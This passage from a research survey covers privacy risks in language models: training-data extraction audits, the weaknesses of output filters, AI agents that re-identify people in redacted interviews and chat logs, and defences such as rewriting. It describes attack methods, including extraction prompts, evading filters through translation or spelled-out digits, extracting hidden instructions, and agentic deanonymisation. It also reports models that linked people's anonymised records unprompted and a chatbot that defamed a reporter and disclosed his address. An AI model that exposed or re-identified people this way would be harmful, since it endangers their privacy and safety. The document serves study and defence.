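Most words in a corpus are harmless, so adding noise to all of them is unnecessary. *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (2021) proposes adding noise only to text that a detector has marked as sensitive. On simulated customer-service chats, perplexity was 3.1 without protection, 10.4 with selective noise and 11.8 with noise everywhere. Selective noise improved only slightly on noise everywhere, partly because 18 per cent of the words in these chats were sensitive.

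The selective guarantee assumes that the detector finds every secret. *Just Fine-tune Twice* (2022), which adapts the idea to larger models, acknowledges that missed secrets would weaken it. Zhao, Li and Wang (2022), in *Provably Confidential Language Modelling*, object that no finite ε holds with an imperfect detector, because a missed secret gets no noise. With a perfect detector, redaction alone would be enough and the noise would be unnecessary.

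Their own method puts the protection where the detector is likely to fail:

1. Remove duplicate sentences.
2. Redact everything the detector marks.
3. Use a second, more cautious detector to find sentences that might still contain a secret.
4. Train with DP-SGD on those sentences and on every sentence that contains a mask, and train normally on the rest.

They compare the resulting model with one trained on data in which a mask replaces the secret. If the detector finds the secret, the two datasets are identical and ε is zero. If it misses the secret, the ε of DP-SGD applies. Averaged over secrets of which the detector misses a share γ (gamma), the guarantee becomes:

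new ε = ln(1 + γ × (e^ε − 1))

| ε of DP-SGD | New ε, 2% missed | New ε, 10% missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

Zhao and colleagues report 0.12 where the table has 0.16, probably because they held δ constant. Redaction improves a strong privacy guarantee far more than a weak one. At an ε of 8, which developers often choose to preserve performance, a detector that finds 90 per cent of secrets lowers ε only to 5.7.

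The researchers planted invented six-digit identity numbers, 20 times each, and varied the detector's miss rate from zero to 50 per cent. With redaction and ordinary training, exposure was low when the detector missed nothing but rose sharply once it missed some numbers. Selective noise failed in the same way. The combined method kept exposure near zero at every miss rate, and for GPT-2 its perplexity was close to that of ordinary training. The 20 copies were identical, so removing duplicates may account for part of this success.

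The averaged guarantee depends on the second detector being almost perfect, because its miss rate is added directly to δ. If it misses 1 per cent of secrets, δ rises from around one in 100,000 to one in 100. A developer without such a detector can treat every sentence as risky and train on all of them with DP-SGD, though this usually reduces the model's performance.

The formula also depends on the first detector's miss rate for the secrets in question. An average rate does not apply to someone whose name the detector always misses. That person's ε stays at the full value set for DP-SGD and grows with each additional record that contains the name.

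## Extraction audits of trained models and tests of output filters

Researchers running a training experiment choose what the model learns, but auditors of a released model can only measure how much personal data it can still reproduce. If it can reproduce any, an output filter is the last safeguard before that data reaches the user.

### How a memorisation audit works

An auditor with access to the training corpus gives the model the first part of a passage (the prefix) and compares the model's continuation with the original. Audits usually use greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most probable token at each step, so the same prompt always produces the same continuation. A continuation counts as exactly memorised if every token matches, and as approximately memorised if only a few differ. A person or a detector then checks which memorised passages contain personal data.

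An auditor who doesn't have the training corpus can have the model write a large amount of text from short prompts and search a collection of web pages for long matches. Milad Nasr and colleagues did this with ChatGPT in 2023 by asking it to repeat a single word forever. It eventually switched to other text, some of which matched web pages word for word and included people's contact details. OpenAI has since blocked that prompt and replaced the model, but blocking a prompt does not remove memorised text. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) cites other work that found closed commercial models such as GPT-4 vulnerable to extraction.

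### Contact details in the Pythia models

Subramani and colleagues had access to the Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia family of open models. They tested Pythia models on 483 items of personal data that they had confirmed by hand while counting such data in the corpus. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before an item and checked whether it completed the item exactly. The largest model they tested reproduced 13.6 per cent of the items and the smallest 2.7 per cent. The table gives the percentage for each type of personal data.

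| Parameters | Email addresses | IP addresses | Phone numbers | Phone numbers with +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 410 million | 8.4 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 1 billion | 12.6 | 7.9 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 16.4 | 11.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6 | 14.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6 | 14.2 | 3.3 | 4.9 |

Models reproduced more email and IP addresses as model size increased up to 2.8 billion parameters. The phone figures show no clear trend, but the percentages imply samples of only 61 and 81 phone numbers, of which no model reproduced more than four.

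According to the paper's abstract, longer training increases memorisation, but the detailed results do not support this. The average similarity between the largest model's output and the real item stayed level from training step 70,000, about halfway, to the final step, 143,000. The model may still have memorised some new items and lost others in that time, as happened with the email addresses that Borkar and colleagues tracked.

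Some of the exact matches may be guesses. If a page introduces Ben Morgan of Morgan Vets, a model could produce ben@morganvets.com without having seen it. Subramani and colleagues did not run the same test on items from outside the training data, so the share of guesses is unknown. Partial matches are even more likely to be guesses. The largest model gave the right area code for 20 per cent of the phone numbers without +1 but the whole number for only 3 per cent. The name of a town in the prompt may be enough to suggest its area code.

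### Prompts in other words and other languages

An attacker who has the exact text before an email address usually has the address too. Nazare and colleagues tested translated prompts instead. They took 16,700 English passages that each led up to an email address, phone number or Twitter handle in the Pile's web pages, and used a language model to translate the passages into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

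Models from the GPT-Neo, GPT-J, Llama and Qwen families completed some of the translated prompts with the correct item. A web search for a sample of the translations found none online, so the models had probably seen only the English originals. The translated prompts recovered a larger share of a model's English leaks when the model was more capable in other languages.

Freely rewording the prompt, even in English, sharply reduced the extraction success rate, and did so more than translating it. An audit that uses exact prefixes therefore probably overstates what an attacker could extract while knowing only roughly what a page was about. But an audit in English alone can miss leaks in other languages. Nazare and colleagues also cite a study in which facts deleted from a model in English usually survived in Spanish or Chinese, so a developer who removes someone's data from a trained model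 should test the removal in several languages.

### Google's tests of its own models

Google has published memorisation audits of several of its models. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google takes passages from across the training data, gives the model 50 tokens of each and compares the next 50 it generates with the original. A continuation counts as approximately memorised if up to 10 per cent of it differs. Google then runs its commercial detector, Sensitive Data Protection, on the memorised outputs, which sorts possible personal data into three levels of severity.

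The reported results improved from one generation to the next. *Gemma* (2024) reports no memorised personal data at the highest severity level but some at the lower two. *Gemma 2* (2024) also reports none at the highest level, and puts lower-severity personal information at 0.00026 per cent of memorised data. A rate that low requires at least 385,000 outputs, so Google may have calculated it from all the outputs it tested, not only the memorised ones. For Gemma 3, Google "observed no personal information in the outputs characterized as memorization" at any level, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same for Google's larger commercial models.

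The latest report, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), contains no such test. It states that Google filtered the training data to remove "certain personal information and other sensitive data" and to reduce the risk of recitation, but it does not name the types of personal data, describe the detector or give a memorisation rate. The earlier zero for Gemma 3 is not evidence about Gemma 4, although Gemma 4 may well memorise less.

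Google's test also counts leaks differently from the one on Pythia. Subramani and colleagues counted an email address if the model reproduced it correctly, whatever came next. In Google's test, nearly all of the 50 tokens have to match. If a model completes "Call Ben Morgan at" with the right phone number but continues with a different sentence from the original, the output is not counted as memorised, so the detector never checks it.

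### What zero detections rule out

Google detected no personal data in memorised outputs and concluded that the rate is low, "below our detection thresholds". How low a rate this result supports depends on the number of outputs checked and the detector's recall.

If a share p of outputs contains personal data, the chance of finding none in n random outputs with a perfect detector is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a zero, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

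p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A real detector finds only part of the personal data. If its recall is R, it flags a share p × R, so the limit becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (n × R)

The table applies this formula to three numbers of memorised outputs, none of which the detector flagged.

| Memorised outputs checked | Limit at recall 1.0 | Limit at recall 0.8 | Limit at recall 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3.8% | 30% |
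| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.38% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.3% |

The Gemma 3 report gives neither number. It describes the detector as designed for high recall, with many false positives, but includes no recall figure. On Larson and Leach's scanned forms, the same service, then called Google DLP, had a recall of 0.82 for dates of birth. Its recall may be higher on text without OCR errors. Recall is zero for types of personal data that the detector does not look for, and the formula sets no limit for them.

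The detector's breadth also gives some indication of the unreported number of memorised outputs. Names and dates are common on web pages, and a tool that ignores context should flag many of them. If it flagged one memorised passage in ten, the chance of no flags in 30 passages would be about 4 per cent. The absence of flags therefore suggests either that Gemma 3 produced few memorised outputs or that they were mostly text such as software licences, which rarely contains personal data.

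The limit is much lower as a share of all prompts. If Google tried a million random passages and found no memorised personal data, a recall of 0.8 would put the limit at about four per million. That is reassuring for an average passage, but a trillion-token corpus contains 10 billion passages of 100 tokens, so up to about 40,000 of them could still leak personal data.

### A harder test of VaultGemma

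An average over random passages can also hide a high memorisation rate among repeated ones. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that Google's VaultGemma, which was trained from scratch with differential privacy, produced no memorised output in about a million tests. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that such a sample consists mostly of passages that occur once, which models almost never memorise.

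They instead chose about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile and whose prefixes have only one continuation there. They excluded passages whose continuation already appears in the prefix. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of the passages exactly. The two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which shares its training recipe, completed 10.9 per cent. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8 per cent.

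Both VaultGemma results can be correct, because they come from different sets of text. The second is also consistent with the model's formal guarantee. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page gives an ε of at most 2 for each training sequence. For a passage that appears in five sequences, the standard calculation raises this bound to 10, which is too weak to rule out memorisation. VaultGemma's corpus is not public, so nobody outside Google knows how often it contains these passages.

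Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 simple prompts, such as "Email address of Alice is". Two of the answers contained details that matched real people on public websites. This is much weaker evidence, as they acknowledge, because they could not check whether the details were in the training data. They drew the prompts from six templates and ten first names, so at most 60 were different, and greedy decoding gave the same answer each time a prompt was repeated. The 1 per cent rate they report should not be used as an estimate for other names.

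### What output filters catch

An output filter checks a model's text in the same way whether the model memorised an item, guessed it or copied it from a document. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*, tested one on a chatbot that answers questions from a store of documents. They wrote 100 synthetic documents, each containing one name, email address, phone number, nine-digit identifier or postal address. They asked the chatbot for each item in three ways and five languages. The filter used patterns for emails, phone numbers and identity numbers.

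None of the 60 email addresses, phone numbers and identifiers got through the filter in any language. By the formula above, that result is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 5 per cent. The filter had no pattern for names or addresses, and these leaked from 87.5 per cent of the relevant documents in English and from 42.5 per cent in Swahili. The Swahili rate was lower mainly because the chatbot found the right document less often and repeated its contents less often.

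Li and colleagues then added a language model that screened each question before the chatbot answered it. This stopped every remaining leak in English, Chinese and German, but names or addresses still leaked from 7.5 per cent of documents in Arabic and 17.5 per cent in Swahili. They tested only malicious questions, so they could not measure how many ordinary ones the screening model would block.

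Independent tests of commercial filters on chatbot answers are scarce, and many public comparisons measure something else. *Poly-Guard* (2025), for example, tests whether guardrails recognise requests and conversations that break regulations, which does not show whether they would find a phone number in an answer. The *Adaptive PII Mitigation Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Amazon Comprehend missed email addresses inside web links, but its authors were comparing Amazon's detector with their own product.

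Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, also recommend a detector they built themselves, for Cisco, but their test is closer to actual use. They adjusted each detector to raise false alarms on 0.1 per cent of 100,000 real chatbot conversations, because they warn that a detector with a good benchmark score can otherwise flag far too much ordinary text. They then measured each detector's recall on two synthetic benchmarks. Theirs had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons using their own labels and in 9 of 14 using the original labels.

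They label a number as personal data only if the text indicates what it is. On one benchmark, this rule removed 59 to 86 per cent of the examples for credit cards, passports and three other types. Two language models reviewed a sample of these removals and agreed with about 70 per cent of them.

A rule like this is risky for an output filter that sees only the answer. If a user asks for Ben Morgan's passport number and the model replies with the number alone, the word "passport" appears only in the question, so the filter could miss the number. OpenAI's Privacy Filter had the same weakness with unlabelled phone numbers. Giving an output filter the question as well as the answer should help.

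### Fragments, paraphrases and near copies

A user can also ask for the answer in a form the filter does not recognise. A pattern that matches 123 456 7890 misses "one two three, four five six, seven eight nine oh" and the last four digits on their own. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Presidio detected 2 per cent of partial mentions and 7 per cent of disguised ones. On the benchmark's most sensitive types of data, Presidio detected 7 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 77 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A language model can therefore catch much of what patterns miss, but it adds cost and delay to every answer.

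*MCPHunt* (2026) measures what exact matching misses in AI agents' outgoing messages. Its detector searches these messages for planted secrets, such as passwords. In 698 runs, the agent had read a secret but the detector found none in its messages. Claude Opus 4.8 examined 150 of these runs and found a secret, a recognisable fragment of one or a description of one in 8 per cent. Nobody checked these judgements against a second judge, and a description may be harmless, so 8 per cent is not the detector's miss rate.

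Other filters compare the answer with protected text instead of looking for types of personal data. One design blocks any answer that shares five consecutive tokens with the protected text. *PSM* (2025) tested such a filter on attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. It worked fairly well against exact copying on some models, but much less well when the attacker asked for a translation or paraphrase. Translation and paraphrase should expose personal data just as easily, because "Morgan has diabetes" reveals the same fact in any language.

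A longer minimum match lets even more through. In Google's tests of Gemma 3, approximate memorisation was about 24 times as common as exact memorisation. A filter that blocked only exact copies of 50 tokens would therefore miss about 96 per cent of the outputs that Google counts as memorised. A copy with one word changed can pass the filter with an address intact. A shorter minimum match would catch more of these outputs but also block common phrases.

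### False alarms and blocked names

*Hardening x402* (2026), which presents a filter for the data that AI agents send with payments, argues that wrongly blocking data is much less harmful than wrongly passing it, because an operator can resend a delayed payment but cannot recall a name from a public ledger. In its test, the name recogniser wrongly flagged 21 ordinary words and service names and had a precision of 0.894.

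The argument is weaker for a chatbot that answers questions about people, because blocking someone's name can harm that person. In August 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot described a German court reporter as a child abuser and fraudster, apparently because he had written about such cases. It also gave his phone number and home address. Magnussen and Böhme recount in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* that the operator responded with a filter that blocked his name completely. The filter stopped the false claims, but it also prevented people from finding his journalism through the chatbot and would presumably block anyone else with the same name.

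### Photographs from image generators

Image generators can reproduce training pictures as well. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to form a picture. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 attack by Carlini and colleagues. They trained 16 such models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, and generated about a million images. They compared these with the training set and recovered 1,280 different training pictures.

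Researchers have also extracted training images from Stable Diffusion, a public generator trained on captioned web images. They chose captions of pictures that occurred many times in the training data. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) reports that they generated 500 images from each caption. If a model has memorised a picture, many of those images look nearly identical, whereas an ordinary caption produces varied ones. Extraction succeeded more often when the training data contained more copies of a picture, and less often after duplicates were removed.

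Later developers responded by removing duplicates from their training data, and *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that exact copying is much rarer in these newer models. It tests Stable Diffusion 2.0 only for a looser kind of copying, in which a generated picture keeps the composition of a training picture but varies the details. A portrait that keeps a similar pose but shows another face does not identify the original person. The evidence on more recent generators is thin. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) notes that verified test sets remain limited for SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, so the researchers made the model memorise 51 pictures to test.

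These tests measure copying in general, not how often a generator reproduces photographs of private people. The extraction results suggest that a model is more likely to reproduce a face that appears on many copies of a web page than one in a single holiday photograph. Blurring before training should protect both, because a model cannot copy sharp features that were absent from its training data. But blurring does not protect faces that the detector missed, and if a caption names the person, an attacker can use that name as a prompt.

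### Memory, guesswork and live search

A correct answer about a person is evidence of failed redaction only if the model learned it from the training data. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) studied how accurately GPT-4o describes ordinary EU residents. In tests with 303 participants, the model was right at least 60 per cent of the time for 11 of 50 personal attributes, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken.

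A model can guess many of these traits from a name. Staufer and Morehouse discuss this problem and point out that accuracy stayed high for less common traits, such as blue eyes, although brown is the most common eye colour worldwide. But blue eyes are common in northern Europe, so a model that takes a name to be Swedish could still guess them without knowing anything else about the person.

Their method builds on *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025), which compares the probabilities a model assigns to true and false versions of a statement. If Ben Morgan lives in Leeds, the test compares "Ben Morgan lives in Leeds" with the same sentence about other places. The later study also describes a comparison with "This person lives in Leeds", which corrects for how probable Leeds is in the model's output regardless of the name. This does not correct for what the name itself suggests, so an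 auditor can repeat the test with invented people whose names suggest the same origin, age and gender. If the model is much more confident about the real Ben Morgan, it probably learned something about him.

Staufer tested 15 models on 200 people and found stronger associations in larger models and for people with more material about them online. This pattern fits memorisation better than guessing from names alone. For a person with little online presence, a correct hair colour is weak evidence of memorisation, while a correct ten-digit phone number is strong evidence because a lucky guess is very unlikely.

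Many chatbots can also search the web while they answer. Copilot had access to a search engine, so the court reporter's address may have come from a live page. To check, an auditor can switch search off and repeat the question, or ask about something that changed after the training data ended. Gemma 4's pre-training data end in January 2025, so it could hardly have memorised a phone number first published a year later.

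| Source of the answer | How an auditor can check | Would redacting the training data prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text | Search is off, and the model does much better on real people than on invented ones with similar names | Yes, if the detector finds every relevant mention |
| Guess | The model does about as well on invented people | No |
| Live search | The answer disappears when search is off | No |

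An output filter can block any item it detects, whichever of these sources the item came from, but it cannot check whether a guess is true. A false claim about a named person can do more harm than a correct phone number.

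## Attempts to identify people in redacted data

Detectors and output filters look for listed types of identifier, but someone trying to work out who a text is about can use any detail in it. Researchers test this risk by trying to name the people in redacted data themselves. Since late 2025 they have mostly used AI agents, which are language models that can search the web and carry out several steps on their own.

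### How ordinary details single someone out

Suppose a country has 50 million adults, and a redacted chat log shows that its author is a vet, lives on a particular island and trained abroad. If one adult in 2,000 is a vet, one in 5,000 lives on the island and one in 20 trained abroad, the expected number of other people who fit is:

50,000,000 × 1/2,000 × 1/5,000 × 1/20 = 0.25

The chance that nobody else fits is then about 78 per cent. Real details are not independent. For example, a farming island may have more vets than average. But each extra detail still quickly shrinks the group of people who fit.

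*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's classic finding that postcode, birth date and gender together single out 87 per cent of the US population. A rough calculation gives a similar result. An average US postcode area has about 10,000 residents, and 80 years of birth dates and two genders make about 58,000 combinations. The chance that no one else in the area shares a given person's combination is about e^(−10,000/58,000), or 84 per cent.

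Masking every such detail, down to training abroad or an unusual laboratory method, would remove much of what makes the text worth keeping.

### Three attempts on the same interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer had asked professionals how they use AI. The participants were 1,000 members of the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Anthropic had redacted some details, and later called the redaction a courtesy to participants rather than a privacy safeguard.

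The interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent project from first idea to final result. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a language model to select the 24 interviews about published work. An agent then searched the web for publications that fitted each description and rated its confidence in each match. It gave its highest rating in seven cases, and Li accepted six of these after comparing methods, timelines and teams by hand. Each attempt cost less than half a dollar and took about four minutes.

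Some of the six publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author. A paper with several authors only narrows the search to a small group. In the seventh case, the paper was probably still under review, and its publication could make the interviewee identifiable. The risk of identification from a redacted text can therefore increase after its release.

Being identified could harm these scientists. Some had criticised colleagues or admitted doubting their own skills, and some had described uses of AI that might break their employers' rules.

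Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews, all of which mentioned past research. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. For the other 22 interviews, the agent refused or gave no name.

*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, October 2026) reported an attempt to identify people in all 1,250 interviews. A first pass produced a confident answer for 124 interviews, but 60 of these answers pointed to the published dataset itself and three to a business. The researchers then repeated the attack up to four times per interview. They accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three runs, at least twice with high confidence. Forty-three interviews met these criteria.

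| Study | Matches | Interviews tried | Share of those tried | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 6 | 24 | 25% | 4.8% of 125 scientists |
| Lermen and colleagues | 9 | 33 | 27% | 7.2% of 125 scientists |
| Wen and Li | 43 | 1,250 | 3.4% | 3.4% of 1,250 professionals |

Most of the difference between 25 and 3.4 per cent comes from the denominator. The higher figure is the estimated risk for a scientist who discusses published work, and the lower one is the estimated risk for a participant picked at random. Four-fifths of the participants came from the general workforce, and many jobs leave no public record as detailed as a scientific paper. Wen and Li found a higher rate among scientists than in the other groups, and only three of their matches were people in creative jobs. The 3.4 per cent average would therefore understate the risk for a scientist. Even that rate would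 be too high for the dataset to pass the EDPB's test of anonymisation.

None of the interviewees has confirmed a match, so all three counts are uncertain. The repeated runs show that the agent's answer is stable, but the agent could be making the same mistake every time. Li's comparison by hand is better evidence for each match, although it relies on one person's judgement. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also found six matches among the scientists with a different agent. They cannot tell whether these are the same six people, because neither study discloses names. The number of identifiable people could also be higher than any of these counts, since agents sometimes refuse and a better agent might find more.

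### When a match is likely to be wrong

A wrong match exposes somebody who was never in the data. How often this happens depends on how many of the people in a dataset have left enough public traces to be found. Lermen and colleagues express the attacker's precision, the share of named people who are correct, as:

precision = p × c / (p × c + p × w + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of people who can be found. Of those people, the attacker names a share c correctly and a share w wrongly. When a person cannot be found, the attacker still names somebody in a share f of cases. The table uses invented values of 0.60 for c and 0.05 for both w and f.

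| Share of people who can be found | Precision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 92% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 1% | 11% |

An attack that works well on people with public profiles can produce mostly false identifications in a general population. An attacker can reduce this problem by requiring stronger evidence before naming anyone. Lermen and colleagues tested this by splitting Reddit users' posting histories in two and having the attack match the halves. Even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, the attack could find about 9 per cent of the matches at 90 per cent precision.

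They also ran their agent on summaries of posts by 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with direct identifiers removed. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers could check every answer. The agent named 226 people (67 per cent) correctly and 25 wrongly. As the researchers acknowledge, these users had never tried to hide, so the success rate would probably be lower for people who had.

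### Synthetic interviews with known subjects

Wen and Li built AgentDoxx, a set of 822 synthetic interviews, so they could check every identification. They chose people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit and linked to public web pages. A language model collected facts from those pages and then wrote an interview about AI at work for each person. Two other models and human reviewers looked for direct identifiers to remove. Human evaluators who tried to tell the resulting interviews from real Anthropic ones were right 49.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

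The five best model set-ups named the right person in 47.0 to 48.3 per cent of the interviews. They could search the web, but the researchers blocked results from the Reddit forum where they had found the subjects. Three models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, identified 15 to 28 per cent without search, using only what they had learned in training. Disabling search therefore does not remove the risk, and neither would deleting a web page after a model has trained on it.

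The models' confidence ratings help an attacker decide which names to trust. For the six strongest set-ups with search, 18 to 45 per cent of all the names they suggested were correct, compared with 89 to 97 per cent of those they rated as high-confidence.

The choice of subjects limits how far these rates apply to other people. All 822 had disclosed their identities, and more than two-fifths were journalists, filmmakers or company heads. The facts in the interviews also come from pages that a search engine can find, whereas a real interviewee mentions many things that no page records. Wen and Li warn against treating the rates as estimates for the population. A nurse or a warehouse worker would probably be much harder to identify.

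When only high-confidence answers are counted, the models identified an average of 51 per cent of the professors but 6 per cent of the actors, so being well known is not the most important factor. A professor's field, university and publications are all indexed online and together match only one person, while many actors share the same film credits.

AgentDoxx is more useful for comparing defences, because the subjects stay the same. Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 of the interviews that at least one of 12 attacking set-ups had already solved. They first masked named entities with Presidio, but at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3 per cent of the 143. Presidio had changed only 0.42 per cent of the characters, because most of the remaining clues were ordinary phrases, such as a role combined with a project and a length of time.

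The 85.3 per cent figure does not apply to all 822 interviews, because no model had identified 316 of them before masking. The sample also contains a large share of easy cases. Kimi K3 identified 97.2 per cent of the sample before masking, but no model identified more than about 78 per cent of the 506 interviews that at least one had identified. However, the figure may be too low. Kimi K3 alone scored exactly 85.3 per cent after masking, so either the other 11 set-ups identified nothing that it missed, or the combined figure should be higher.

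### Chat logs and search histories

Ko and colleagues also tested chat logs, which AI developers redact in far greater numbers than interviews. They chose 30 conversations with personal content from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, masked the names, email addresses and file paths, and gave all 30 to an agent at once. The agent named one person by combining an affiliation, a research topic, a rough location and the timing of some events. The logs came from a group of at most 12 people linked to the researchers, and the researchers confirmed that the named person belonged to this group. The agent had no list of members to choose from, so a lucky guess is unlikely.

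The 30 conversations came from at most 12 people, so one match among them is not a rate of one person in 30. The researchers had also picked conversations likely to contain clues. They similarly chose 40 of the search histories that AOL released in 2006 because these repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. The agent found ten matches that public records supported. Ko and colleagues say that such cases show that identification is possible, but not how often it would succeed in practice.

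They also found that an agent may identify someone without being asked to. They made pairs of small tables, one anonymised and one not, with exactly one person in both. When a user asked a harmless question, such as whether writing reviews goes with higher spending, Claude 4.5 linked the shared person's two records in 77 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in 13 per cent. An instruction to protect privacy reduced these rates to 7 per cent and zero, but made the models slightly worse at answering the question. Such an instruction suits a company that wants to prevent accidental identification by its own analysts, but an attacker can leave it out.

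### Rewriting and false details

If ordinary phrases identify people, a defence has to change them. The table shows the average success of the 12 attackers in Wen and Li's test after each treatment.

| Treatment | Characters changed | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking with Presidio, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Masking passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
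| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

False details worked slightly better than the other treatments and needed fewer changes than most. But at least one attacker still identified 99 of the 143 people. Some passages kept the true details, and several models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors. The researchers also started from a list of the facts known about each person, which a developer redacting real text would not have. False details make the text less accurate and might lead an attacker to an innocent person.

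Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, tried a gentler form of rewriting. Their system, AURA, uses a web-searching model to find details that could identify the speaker. It masks those details and has a language model fill each gap with something less specific. For example, it might replace "sensor physicist" with "scientist who works with measuring equipment". AURA produces several versions and picks the one that reveals the least. If versions tie, it picks the one that keeps the most useful content.

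A test of AURA used 53 real Anthropic interviews that an earlier attack had traced to one person or a small group of authors. The group matches help explain why this number is higher than 43. Three models then attacked each rewritten interview.

To measure usefulness, the researchers paired each fact about an interviewee's background with each fact about how that person uses AI. A pair counted as preserved only if a reader could still recover both facts.

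| Method | Identified out of 53, by attacker | Fact pairs that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier system with repeated rewriting | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each interview | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

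Random word replacement here is a form of differential privacy. At its strongest setting it hid everyone but left nothing a reader could use.

Almost all the facts that AURA loses are background facts about the person. With one of the language models, 97.5 per cent of the facts about AI use survived, but only 75.0 per cent of the facts about the person did. The rewritten interviews would still be useful for studying how professionals use AI, but less suitable for comparing specialised fields.

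With a sample of only 53, zero identifications is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.7 per cent, and seven with a rate of up to 25 per cent. The researchers note that future attackers may do better. Rewriting also introduces errors. Human readers found at least one false statement in 16 of the 122 rewritten passages they checked. AURA needs many language-model calls for each document, so it is practical for a thousand interviews but not for a web corpus of billions of pages.

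### Recovering the masked words

Attackers can also try to recover the masked text. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) describes a system that searches background documents for relevant passages, which a language model then uses to fill each gap. On Wikipedia biographies, the system restored 80 per cent of the masked items when the background documents included the original biography, and about 8 per cent when they included only the rest of Wikipedia.

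The same pattern appeared in the court cases that Pilán and colleagues had annotated. The system restored less than 1 per cent of the masked items without background documents, about 11 per cent with legal summaries and similar texts, and 66 per cent with the original judgments. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025), Charpentier and Lison switched to a model that reasons before it answers and combined its guesses from several runs. This raised the share restored with summaries and similar texts to 15 per cent, while the share restored with the original judgments was 57 per cent.

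The highest figures describe a worst case rather than a likely attack, because an attacker who has the original text does not need to recover the redacted details. Even the middle figures may be too high, because the background collection included articles that a language model had written about the cases under attack.

In other tests, models recovered little of the redacted data. In *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet restored fewer than 10 per cent of the masked tokens. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that a Claude model recovered 1.53 per cent of the values hidden by placeholders in 100 messages, and none of those replaced by realistic substitutes. The difference is probably only a few values, so it is weak evidence that substitutes are safer.

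People can sometimes be identified even when little of the redacted text can be recovered. The attacks on the Anthropic interviews relied on the words that redaction had left in place and did not need to restore the missing ones. Charpentier and Lison also had a model rank the 127 people in their court cases by how well each fitted a document. With the text still masked, the right name was among the top ten for 28 per cent of the documents, compared with 8 per cent by chance. Filling the gaps using general background documents raised this only to between 31 and 33 per cent.

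Identifying people may be harder in court decisions than in interviews about published research. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which even the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions but did well on Wikipedia articles.

### Faces behind a blur

Attackers can try to undo the obfuscation in a photograph or recognise the person despite it. *HYDRO* (2026) presents a system designed to resist attempts to undo it. The system replaces each face with a synthetic one, adds random noise and uses a diffusion model to clean up the result. The paper argues that recovering the image precisely is infeasible without the exact noise and the model. But an attacker may need only a rough likeness to recognise someone. The noise also lowers image quality.

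Most released datasets use simpler methods. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, compared four of them for Meta and found that Gaussian blur, the most common, protects faces least. A blurred pixel is a weighted average of the pixels around it, so the original information is spread out but not destroyed. Their attack looks for an image x that, after the same blurring process G, comes as close as possible to the published image y:

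recovered image = the x that minimises ‖y − G(x)‖

Common image software rounds and approximates its calculations, which makes the blur harder to reverse, but the attack could still undo it well enough to break privacy.

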